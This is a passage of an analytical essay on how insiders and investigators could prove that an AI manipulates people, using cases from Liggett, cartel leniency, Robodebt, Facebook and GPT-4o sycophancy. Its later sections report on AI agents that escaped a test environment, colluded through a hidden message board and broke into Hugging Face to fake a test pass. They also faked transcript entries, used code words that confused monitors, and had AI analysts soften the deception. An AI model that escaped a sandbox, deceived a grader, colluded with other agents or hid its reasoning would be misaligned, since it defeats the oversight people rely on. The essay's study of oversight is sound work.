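LeBow also wanted to settle because he was trying to win control of RJR Nabisco, a much larger rival. John Coffee, a law professor quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Agrees to Settle a Health Suit*, thought this takeover battle was the whole reason for the defection. Any company that merged with Liggett could share its cheap settlement. Coffee compared the deal to a plea bargain, in which the first criminal to give evidence gets the best terms. Liggett could also cancel the class-action deal if the other companies won that case.

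A year later the states asked for more. In March 1997 Liggett settled with 22 of them, admitted that smoking is addictive and causes cancer, and conceded that the industry had marketed cigarettes to minors. It also promised a quarter of its pre-tax profits for 25 years, but it had no profits, so the attorneys general did not expect money from that promise (Business Insurance, *Tobacco company breaks ranks*, 1997). They wanted Liggett's witnesses and documents. The documents reportedly included its lawyers' notes from about 30 years of meetings with lawyers for the other tobacco companies (The Spokesman-Review).

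Before the states had announced the deal, Philip Morris, the market leader, obtained a temporary court order blocking the release of the documents, according to The Independent. Liggett still sent documents to four states and to the Justice Department, which was investigating whether the industry had lied about the health risks (Washington State Attorney General's *Gregoire fights release tobacco documents*).

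In the inequality, S was small because Liggett's business was failing and the lawsuits made silence dangerous. D was large because Liggett's files incriminated everyone. Liggett's weakness therefore explains much of its decision, but weakness alone would have led to bankruptcy. The states gave it something to gain by talking, which they could do because they were already suing and were willing to let it go on selling cigarettes.

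A struggling AI developer might make a similar bargain, but it would probably have less to offer. Liggett had attended its rivals' meetings, while a small developer would know only what its own tests showed and perhaps what a few recruits had told it about their last employer. It would also have to be facing a lawsuit that could ruin it, and people don't sue over a chatbot's manipulation if they don't know it happened.

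### Making silence a race

Competition authorities offer something like Liggett's bargain to any company that has joined a cartel, a secret agreement between rivals to fix prices or share out customers. Under a leniency programme, the first member to confess escapes some or all of the punishment. More than 50 countries and jurisdictions have such a programme.

Suppose two companies run the same illegal chatbot, and each could prove the other's guilt. The fine is 10 each, and each would also lose profits worth 3 if the chatbot had to stop. The authority has a 10% chance of finding out on its own.

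Without leniency, a company that confesses loses 13 for certain, while silence costs it 1.3 on average if the other company also stays silent, so neither confesses. If the first to confess gets full immunity, confessing first costs only 3. That is still more than 1.3, so two companies that trust each other completely will stay silent. But a company that puts the chance of exposure above 23% expects silence to cost it more than 3. The authority alone has a 10% chance of exposing them, so a company will pass that threshold if it sees about a 15% chance that the other will confess. Each knows that the other can make the same calculation, which gives both another reason to confess quickly.

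A week before Spain opened its programme in 2008, cartel members were queuing outside the competition authority's offices to be first.

Measuring the effect is harder, because nobody can count the cartels that authorities never find. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, therefore studied the pattern of discovered cartels. He reasoned that if leniency exposes existing cartels and deters new ones, discoveries should jump when it begins and then fall below their old level. The US strengthened its leniency programme substantially in 1993, and Miller found this pattern in data on every US cartel prosecution over a 20-year period that included the change. He concluded that leniency improved both detection and deterrence. Other changes in enforcement during those years may explain part of the result, and Brenner's 2009 study of the European Union's first programme did not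 find a similar effect.

Laboratory experiments avoid the counting problem because the researchers see every cartel. In Hinloopen and Soetevent's *Laboratory Evidence on the Effectiveness of Corporate Leniency Programs* (2008), participants played rival sellers who could discuss prices and then report one another. When the first to report could escape the fine, fewer participants formed cartels, and those cartels were less stable. Some other experiments found that the surviving cartels charged higher prices, perhaps because only the most trusting groups still risked forming one.

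An AI version would need a defined offence, a serious penalty and an authority able to grant immunity. If the fine in the example were 1 instead of 10, a company would keep quiet unless it thought exposure at least 75% likely. California's capped fines would be far too low to start a race to confess among companies worth hundreds of billions. Europe's ban comes closer because its fines are much larger, but the AI Act does not offer immunity to the first company that confesses.

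Leniency also works only when there are accomplices who might confess first. Members of a cartel all know what they agreed to, but a developer that manipulates users on its own has no partner who could report it, and its corporate customers may not know about the manipulation. Immunity might work better inside the company, where a manager and an engineer who had both seen the test results would each have to wonder whether the other would report them first.

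### Robodebt: how officials kept an unlawful system running

An automated system can help officials deliver what ministers have promised, though it rarely earns them money. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which demanded repayments from people who had received welfare benefits from 2015 to 2019, shows how strong the motive to deliver can be. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), examined who had known that the scheme was unlawful.

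The method was called income averaging. Suppose a student earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The tax office's records showed annual earnings of $13,000. If she didn't supply other evidence, the system divided this by 26 and recorded earnings of $500 for every fortnight, including those when she had no work. The government then told her to repay benefits she had been entitled to. The law required it to use her actual earnings for each fortnight.

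Robodebt used ordinary software without machine learning. It pressured people more than it manipulated them, although its designers left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. Robodebt is still useful evidence about officials who depended on an automated system.

The government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years from the package that included Robodebt. Before the scheme, staff checked about 20,000 cases a year by hand. The plan called for 866,857 reviews, which would have taken them 43 years at that rate, so the government would have lost the savings if it had abandoned automation.

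Warnings about the scheme came early and often. The Department of Human Services ran it, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and law behind it.

| Date | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services lawyers doubted that averaging was lawful | The proposal that went to a cabinet committee did not mention averaging |
| 2016 | Compliance officer Colleen Taylor told her superiors that the process was unsound | The scheme expanded |
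| January 2017 | The acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice | Officials stopped work on the request |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice said that averaging was not permissible | Nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors advised that averaging could not prove a debt in a case before the Federal Court | The department avoided a ruling and sought a further opinion |
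| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General said that averaging alone could not establish a debt | The government stopped relying on it in November |

Junior staff did most of the speaking up. When the head of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell, told employees in January 2017 that nothing had changed in how the department calculated debts, Taylor wrote back that Campbell was being misled. She described herself as a loyal employee who had only ever raised concerns internally. Senior officials met her and assured her they were considering her suggestions, but she retired that July, convinced nothing would change (The Canberra Times).

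*More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023) collects anonymous submissions to the inquiry in which others described harsher treatment. One said managers had threatened staff who wanted to take their objections higher. Another made a formal internal disclosure and believed the department dismissed them for it. A third resigned because the work was hurting people. A fourth described a colleague who told a planning meeting that the idea was illegal and was not invited back. The accounts are unverified, but they cover most of what Hirschman would have expected, and none of the four acts stopped the scheme.

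One worker went to a journalist in January 2017. The minister for human services, Alan Tudge, dictated a response less than 15 minutes after hearing of it, and none of his comments addressed the claim that the debts were wrong, according to extracts from the inquiry's report in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. By then newspapers were already full of stories about people with false debts. Another insider's account added little, because the missing evidence was the 2014 legal advice, which few frontline staff could have seen.

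The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, was well placed to use that advice. Social Services first sent him a newer opinion supporting averaging. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials supplied the 2014 document with an explanation that the Royal Commission found untrue. In April 2017 he reported that the system followed the law, and ministers cited his report against their critics for the next two years (Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023)). An independent authority can therefore prolong a harmful scheme if the insiders who brief it are defending the scheme.

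### Why senior officials stayed quiet

The Royal Commission mainly blamed pressure. It described a drive for savings, ministers who expressed their views strongly and officials who were afraid to deliver bad news. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) records the commission's conclusion that the chief lawyer at Human Services did not recommend independent legal advice because she knew senior executives didn't want it. In this account, officials understood the problem and judged that raising it would damage their careers.

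Insecure jobs may have added to the pressure. Andrew Podger, a former public service commissioner, told The Canberra Times that department heads once had permanent posts but now serve five-year terms, which makes frank advice riskier. He thought their caution spread to the officials below them. A minister's power over reappointment resembles a ruling party's control of future office, although an Australian official who loses her post has little else to fear from the government.

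A later inquiry makes this evidence less clear. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, who included Campbell and the chief lawyer, as well as Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet.

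The anti-corruption commission also accepted that some officials were honestly mistaken. It accepted that two of the scheme's developers believed it did nothing new, since staff had long used averaging as a last resort, and that two Social Services officials who first thought a new law was necessary changed their minds within weeks. The earlier Royal Commission had not found it credible that anyone closely involved believed a new law was no longer needed. The anti-corruption commission heard its witnesses about ten years after the events, when they had strong reason to remember being sincere. But it also had the earlier evidence, and it was applying a stricter test, whether each person had acted corruptly.

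Both explanations probably apply, but to different people, and they call for different remedies. Secure jobs and legal protection can help an official who knows that a system is unlawful and fears saying so, but not one who has persuaded himself that it is lawful. The Australian Public Service Commission, which investigated breaches of the officials' code of conduct, described experienced people who fixed on a single goal and relied too heavily on assumptions. A manipulative AI could encourage such self-persuasion if it drafted the briefings that its overseers read.

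Growing harm did not change many minds either. The Royal Commission knew of several people who had died by suicide after the scheme raised debts against them. Some of these deaths led the department to review that person's case, but none led it to review the whole scheme.

People outside the government stopped the scheme. Two recipients challenged their debts in the Federal Court, and the government settled the second case after the Solicitor-General's advice. Renée Leon, a later head of Human Services, testified that she had urged the minister to end the scheme and that he at first dismissed her calls (Goulburn Post). The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of $1.75 billion. In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times (Wong 2024, *Calls for 'blinkered' robodebt officials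 to face music*). An official deciding in 2016 whether to speak up would have had little reason to expect these outcomes.

The recipients could sue because each had a letter stating a sum of money, and some had payslips proving the sum wrong. Someone steered by a chatbot toward supporting a tax has no such documents. If officials behaved as they did in Australia, a manipulative system could run for much longer than four years.

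The Royal Commission recommended that any legal advice on whether a proposal needs a new law should go to ministers with the proposal. The government has since adopted this remedy, which doesn't depend on an official having the courage to raise the advice. A similar rule could require an AI system's test results to go automatically to whoever approves its use. An official who wanted to hide the results would then have to remove them, which is riskier than failing to mention them.

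### What it would take to switch off

When its online system failed, Human Services could still go back to using people, and it brought in large numbers of temporary staff. An organisation that has used AI for years may no longer have anyone who could train temporary staff.

Companies can become dependent on a model even when its developer has no hold over them. Some Chinese developers let anyone download their models and run them privately, so a customer can keep using its copy even if the developer objects. But a November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that American companies would need years to remove such models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Its examples include Airbnb and DoorDash, which it says chose the models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and good. The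 chairmen want to restrict these models, so they had a reason to stress companies' reliance on them. If they are roughly right, a company that discovered manipulation in its own copy might be free to complain at once but unable to stop using it.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the episode as part of a de facto licensing system. Customers had to manage without the two models for 19 days, but they could use Anthropic's other models or those of its rivals, so the episode is weak evidence of what would happen to an organisation that had no substitute.

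The order also shows that officials can act against an AI without defecting. A regulator who believed an engineer's evidence could stop a system for every customer at once, so no company would have to be the first to give it up. But the same power could protect a manipulative AI that the government found useful. If a developer threatened to reveal what the system was doing, officials could withhold permission for its next model, much as the rulers Arriola studied could withhold credit.

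Officials who run their own services on a system would find such an order harder to give. Suppose a benefits agency's AI handles 10,000 claims a day, and the remaining staff could handle 500. A 19-day shutdown would leave 180,500 people waiting for a decision. If the agency had kept enough trained staff to handle half the claims, the number would be 95,000. The agency's head would have to answer for the backlog even if she was right about the manipulation. Some claimants might also want the system back, as many users did when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

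## Who can prove that an AI is manipulating people

The agency's head would need strong evidence before shutting down a service that claimants wanted, and manipulation is harder to prove than fraud. A false medical bill contradicts the patient's records, but a manipulative conversation may contain nothing false. If a man asks a chatbot about a new tax and it brings up his mother's hospital bills, it could be playing on his fears or giving him a relevant example, and one conversation is rarely enough to tell which. Someone can detect the effect only by comparing many people who used the system with similar people who used something else.

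### How many people the comparison takes

Suppose a chatbot raises support for the tax from 50% to 53%. To detect this, a tester could randomly give one group the suspect chatbot and another group a neutral one, then ask everyone about the tax. Two groups always differ a little by luck, so they have to be large enough for a 3-point gap to stand out. The usual approximation for the number of people in each group is

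n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here p is the original level of support (0.5) and d is the shift (0.03). The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. The test therefore needs about 4,360 people in each group. With only 500 in each, the tester would miss the shift about five times in six. Detecting a one-point shift, which could still decide a close referendum, would take about 39,000 people in each group, nine times as many as a three-point shift.

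This assumes she knows which opinion the chatbot is pushing. If she didn't know and tested 707 political issues, she could expect about 35 false alarms. A threshold strict enough to prevent them would raise the number of people she needs to nearly 13,000 in each group. An internal memo that mentioned the tax would save her a lot of this work, even if it proved nothing about the chatbot's effect.

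A developer could run this test easily. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the two groups together would have included fewer than one user in 50,000. But an engineer acting alone would need permission to change what users see and to ask about their politics, and asking for it would reveal her suspicion.

An insurer with 100,000 customers could send half of them to its chatbot and half to human staff, then compare what they bought. This would show whether the chatbot sold more insurance, which the insurer might welcome, but not whether it influenced customers on taxes. Officials can recruit volunteers for their own experiment, but it would probably test only a few minutes of conversation, while real manipulation might build up over months or affect only certain users.

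### An experiment with 77,000 people

The UK government's AI Security Institute has helped to run such an experiment. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. (Ratings carry more information than yes-or-no answers, so this design needs fewer people. If ratings typically varied by 25 points, about 1,090 in each group would be enough to detect a 3-point shift.)

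The most useful result for detection comes from a direct comparison of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They were the same size and differed only in post-training, the stage at which a developer shapes how a finished model responds. The March 2025 version moved opinions 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, notes that OpenAI was using the March version in ChatGPT at the time. An ordinary product update can therefore change persuasive power by about as much as in the worked example, and someone reading a handful of conversations would be unlikely to notice.

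The experiment also suggests that an investigator who searched only for messages tailored to a person's weaknesses could miss most of the persuasive effect, because giving the models information about each participant added less than half a point on average. Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

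Investigators can therefore also check the claims in a sample of conversations, which requires no comparison group. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims this way, using AI and professional fact-checkers. This method could expose a system that relied on falsehoods, but not one that told each user only the true facts that favoured the tax.

Manipulation is harder to prove after a delay because its effect fades. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the original change. If a 3-point shift shrank to 1.2 points before a regulator started looking, she would need about 27,000 people in each group to detect it.

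These models had instructions to persuade, so the results show what they can do, not what they do unprompted. A large effect also doesn't prove manipulation, since a good argument can change minds too. Comparing chatbots with human persuaders would help with this second problem. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a comparison, an experiment on immigration in which some participants talked to one of four chatbots, some watched a human advocate and some watched an unrelated video. A regulator could use the same design to test whether a company's chatbot has more influence than a person making the same case.

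### What Frances Haugen copied

Experiments can show that a system changes people, but not what its maker knew. Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in 2021, and gave them to the Wall Street Journal, Congress and the SEC.

Some of the documents described research on Instagram, which Facebook owned. One slide reported that the app made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Other documents covered a 2018 change to Facebook's news feed that favoured posts likely to attract comments and shares. European political parties had told the company's researchers that the change was pushing them toward more negative posts. Staff proposed remedies, and the Journal reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, resisted some of them.

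Facebook disputed what the research meant. It said the one-in-three figure applied only to girls who already had body-image problems, and that some of the studies were small. It also said that on 11 of the 12 issues in one survey, struggling girls were more likely to say Instagram helped than hurt. Zuckerberg said it was illogical to think Facebook would promote anger for profit, because advertisers don't want to appear beside angry posts.

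The company's objection to the surveys was reasonable, because they recorded what girls thought Instagram had done to them and had no comparison group to establish that it had. The documents were so damaging because they showed that Facebook's own staff had reached these conclusions and told their superiors. An outsider could also have surveyed teenagers, but couldn't have shown that. An engineer with similar documents about a chatbot could show that managers knew of a problem, even if scientists were still arguing about its size.

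Haugen could copy the papers because Facebook had done the research and let many employees read it. The New York Times reported that the company afterwards closed some internal safety discussion groups to most staff. An AI company could protect itself more thoroughly by never commissioning such research.

### The flattery that passed its tests

OpenAI had no test for flattery when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. The new version praised people excessively and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to several changes that had each looked helpful alone. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users can favour answers that agree with them. Nobody seems to have intended the result, and it is debatable whether it counts as manipulation. But the model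 did influence people's feelings in a way that many of them rejected once they noticed it.

Before the release, the automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who had been given the update liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they had no measurement to support this, and the company released it because of the favourable user trial.

The trial couldn't have caught the problem, because flattery that works makes people like a product more. The same is true of any manipulation users enjoy, so a company that judges its models by user approval may end up preferring a manipulative one.

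OpenAI completed the release on a Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong with the model's behaviour, and users were posting absurd examples online. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The correction was this fast partly because anyone could recognise the flattery in their own conversations, whereas no single conversation would reveal a 3-point shift in opinion about a tax.

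Before the release, an employee who wanted to warn the public could have offered only the testers' unease as evidence. She would have been in the position of the engineer with a hunch in the earlier inequality, whose D is too low for her to speak even with perfect legal protection. OpenAI has since promised to test for flattery and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release. If it keeps records of those tests, a future insider could use them as evidence.

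She might also have to contradict the system's users. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, then brought the older model back within days because users protested. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed an attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Users protested again when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, although the company said that only 0.1% of users still used it every day (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). If ChatGPT had 500 million users, that would be half a million people.

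*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. The protests don't establish that this happened. OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had asked for more time to move creative work to another model, which is an ordinary reason to object. The version they were defending was also not the one from that April weekend. But a company accused of manipulation could present thousands of satisfied users, most of them sincere, as witnesses in its favour.

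### What internal records added at Hugging Face

After the Hugging Face incident, outsiders read some of the internal records and came away with a different account from the company's first one. That makes the incident useful here, even though it had nothing to do with changing people's opinions.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could break into software. Some of them escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own and said all the evidence suggested they were fixated on finding solutions to the test.

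OpenAI then let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine records at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately but had found a place to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their aim seems to have been less to steal answers than to learn how the test was graded so they could fake a pass.

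This corrected OpenAI's first explanation, which matters for prevention because better protection for the answers wouldn't have stopped agents that were trying to deceive the grader. Only someone with the messages and the agents' written reasoning could tell the difference, and Hugging Face had neither.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day as METR's findings, admitted that an internal team had seen signs in late May of the message board and of forbidden internet access. The people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant those signs were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several such warnings. So some insiders had relevant evidence for weeks, but it didn't reach people who understood it. Rewards and legal protection for whistleblowers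 would have done little to fix that.

### Documents, data and testimony

The three kinds of evidence in these cases prove different things, and a company can answer each of them differently.

| Evidence | What it shows best | The likely reply | How outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | What managers knew, and when | The quotations are out of context | Ask for the full documents |
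| Data | Whether people changed, and by how much | The test was unrealistic or too small | Repeat the test |
| Testimony | Why people acted, and where to look | The witness is mistaken or resentful | Find a second witness |

Testimony is the easiest evidence for an insider to give, because she can rely on memory alone, but it is also the weakest on its own. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, offered mainly testimony about what his colleagues believed. When some of them confirmed it, the public learned that they were worried but not whether they were right.

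Data are the most important evidence of manipulation, because without them a company can say that its product merely persuades. But data may not show whether the company intended the effect. If support for a tax rose 3 points among a chatbot's users, the developer could call it an accident of training. OpenAI gave that explanation for its chatbot's flattery, and it was plausible. A memo in which someone at the company asked for the effect would rule that explanation out. An insider with access to both the data and the memo would be much harder to dismiss than one with access to only one of them, though copying them also exposes her to a lawsuit over trade secrets.

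### How the evidence could disappear

Proving that an AI is manipulating people depends on people who see what the system does, and AI may reduce their number. According to the July 2026 staff letter, quoted in The Indian Express, leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Four people familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters that tests already sometimes produce data faster than employees can review it, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*.

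Suppose each person who reviews a system's records has a 1% chance of both noticing manipulation and reporting it. If reviewers act independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 39% with 50 reviewers and 5% with five. People in a small group are less likely to wait for a colleague to speak up, but that only helps if at least one of them has seen the evidence.

AI agents could in principle be witnesses. Some agents at OpenAI declined to join the attack, and one wrote that it was clearly unethical. But Huo reported that researchers were struck that the agents seemed more interested in working with one another than in alerting people.

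Records can also become harder to trust because agents can fake them. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained faked entries, which showed one command when the agent had run another. The fakes it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR couldn't rule out better ones. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and METR could see what these agents were attempting largely because they hadn't altered theirs. They apparently assumed that the grader wouldn't look at it.

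An investigator would lose that advantage if models reasoned in a form that people couldn't read, or learned to make their reasoning look harmless to whoever was checking it. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, had warned that the company was losing its ability to monitor this reasoning. The reasoning can already be hard to follow. According to METR, the agents used code words such as "poisoned", which meant that an agent had already seen an answer it wasn't supposed to have. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the code words often confused the investigators' AI tools, but that the researchers were fluent in them by the end.

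If an AI's reasoning were unreadable, investigators would lose the most direct evidence that it intended to manipulate someone. A chatbot's reply about hospital bills could be meant to inform or to manipulate, but the intent would be clear if the chatbot had written in its reasoning that the bills would frighten this user into supporting the tax. Without that evidence, investigators would have to rely on comparisons of many replies.

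Insiders may also be misled by the system they are supposed to watch. METR's team had six days to go through more than a thousand very long transcripts, so it gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These analysts often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change under an innocent description, but the AI analyst's write-up did not make the deception clear. A second analyst, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first may have made it sound too worrying, because other agents had approved the change.

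METR saw no sign that its analysts were lying, but it wasn't confident it would have noticed. An engineer who checks a chatbot by reading AI-written summaries can't be confident of noticing lies either, and she may not have three colleagues to argue with about what the summaries left out. She could stay loyal with a clear conscience because the summaries gave her no reason to leave.

There are partial remedies. METR traced 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them and found that its transcripts covered well over 95% of the relevant message traffic. A small team can do such a check by hand. An engineer could also read a random sample of conversations in full, or have a rival company's model analyse them, although the two models might share a blind spot.

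### Letting outsiders look

Outside evaluators can make up for some of these losses, because they have no shares in the company and can ask for evidence that no single employee would dare to collect. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) notes that employees may tell an outside reviewer about problems they haven't raised with senior managers. Answering a question in an interview that the company arranged is much safer than leaking a file, so K falls, and a reviewer who can then ask for the file raises D. Other employees may censor themselves, though, and the dismissal of Korbak, METR's main technical contact, won't have encouraged them to be frank.

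How much evaluators can prove depends on the terms of their access. OpenAI chose which weeks METR could investigate and excluded how the behaviour arose in training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. In a New York Times article reprinted by The Indian Express, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said the investigation had arguably missed the most important parts. METR also couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away. For the first two visits, METR worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted the gaps, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set for the last visit. METR praised OpenAI's staff as forthcoming.

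According to The Decoder, METR thinks future investigators will need to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Sam Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, according to KJZZ.

An evaluator looking for manipulation would also need the results of the company's user trials, and the right to add questions about people's opinions to the next trial. She would want to read users' conversations too, but these would contain private details about people's illnesses and marriages. The Hugging Face investigators didn't have this problem because their transcripts came from machines. She could avoid it by reading only conversations that volunteers agreed to share, but volunteers might differ from other users.

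Companies have good reason to worry about leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by outside parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. To reduce this risk, they suggest tracking which files a reviewer opens and limiting each reviewer to part of the material. A more basic limitation is that a compliance review checks whether a company follows its own safety rules, which typically cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A company could therefore pass while its chatbot was changing votes.

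Evaluators also have something to lose. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits during the investigation, and its work depends on companies inviting it back. It acknowledged that fear of discouraging companies from future cooperation had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. An evaluator whose access a company can withdraw benefits from staying on good terms with that company, a little as an insider does.
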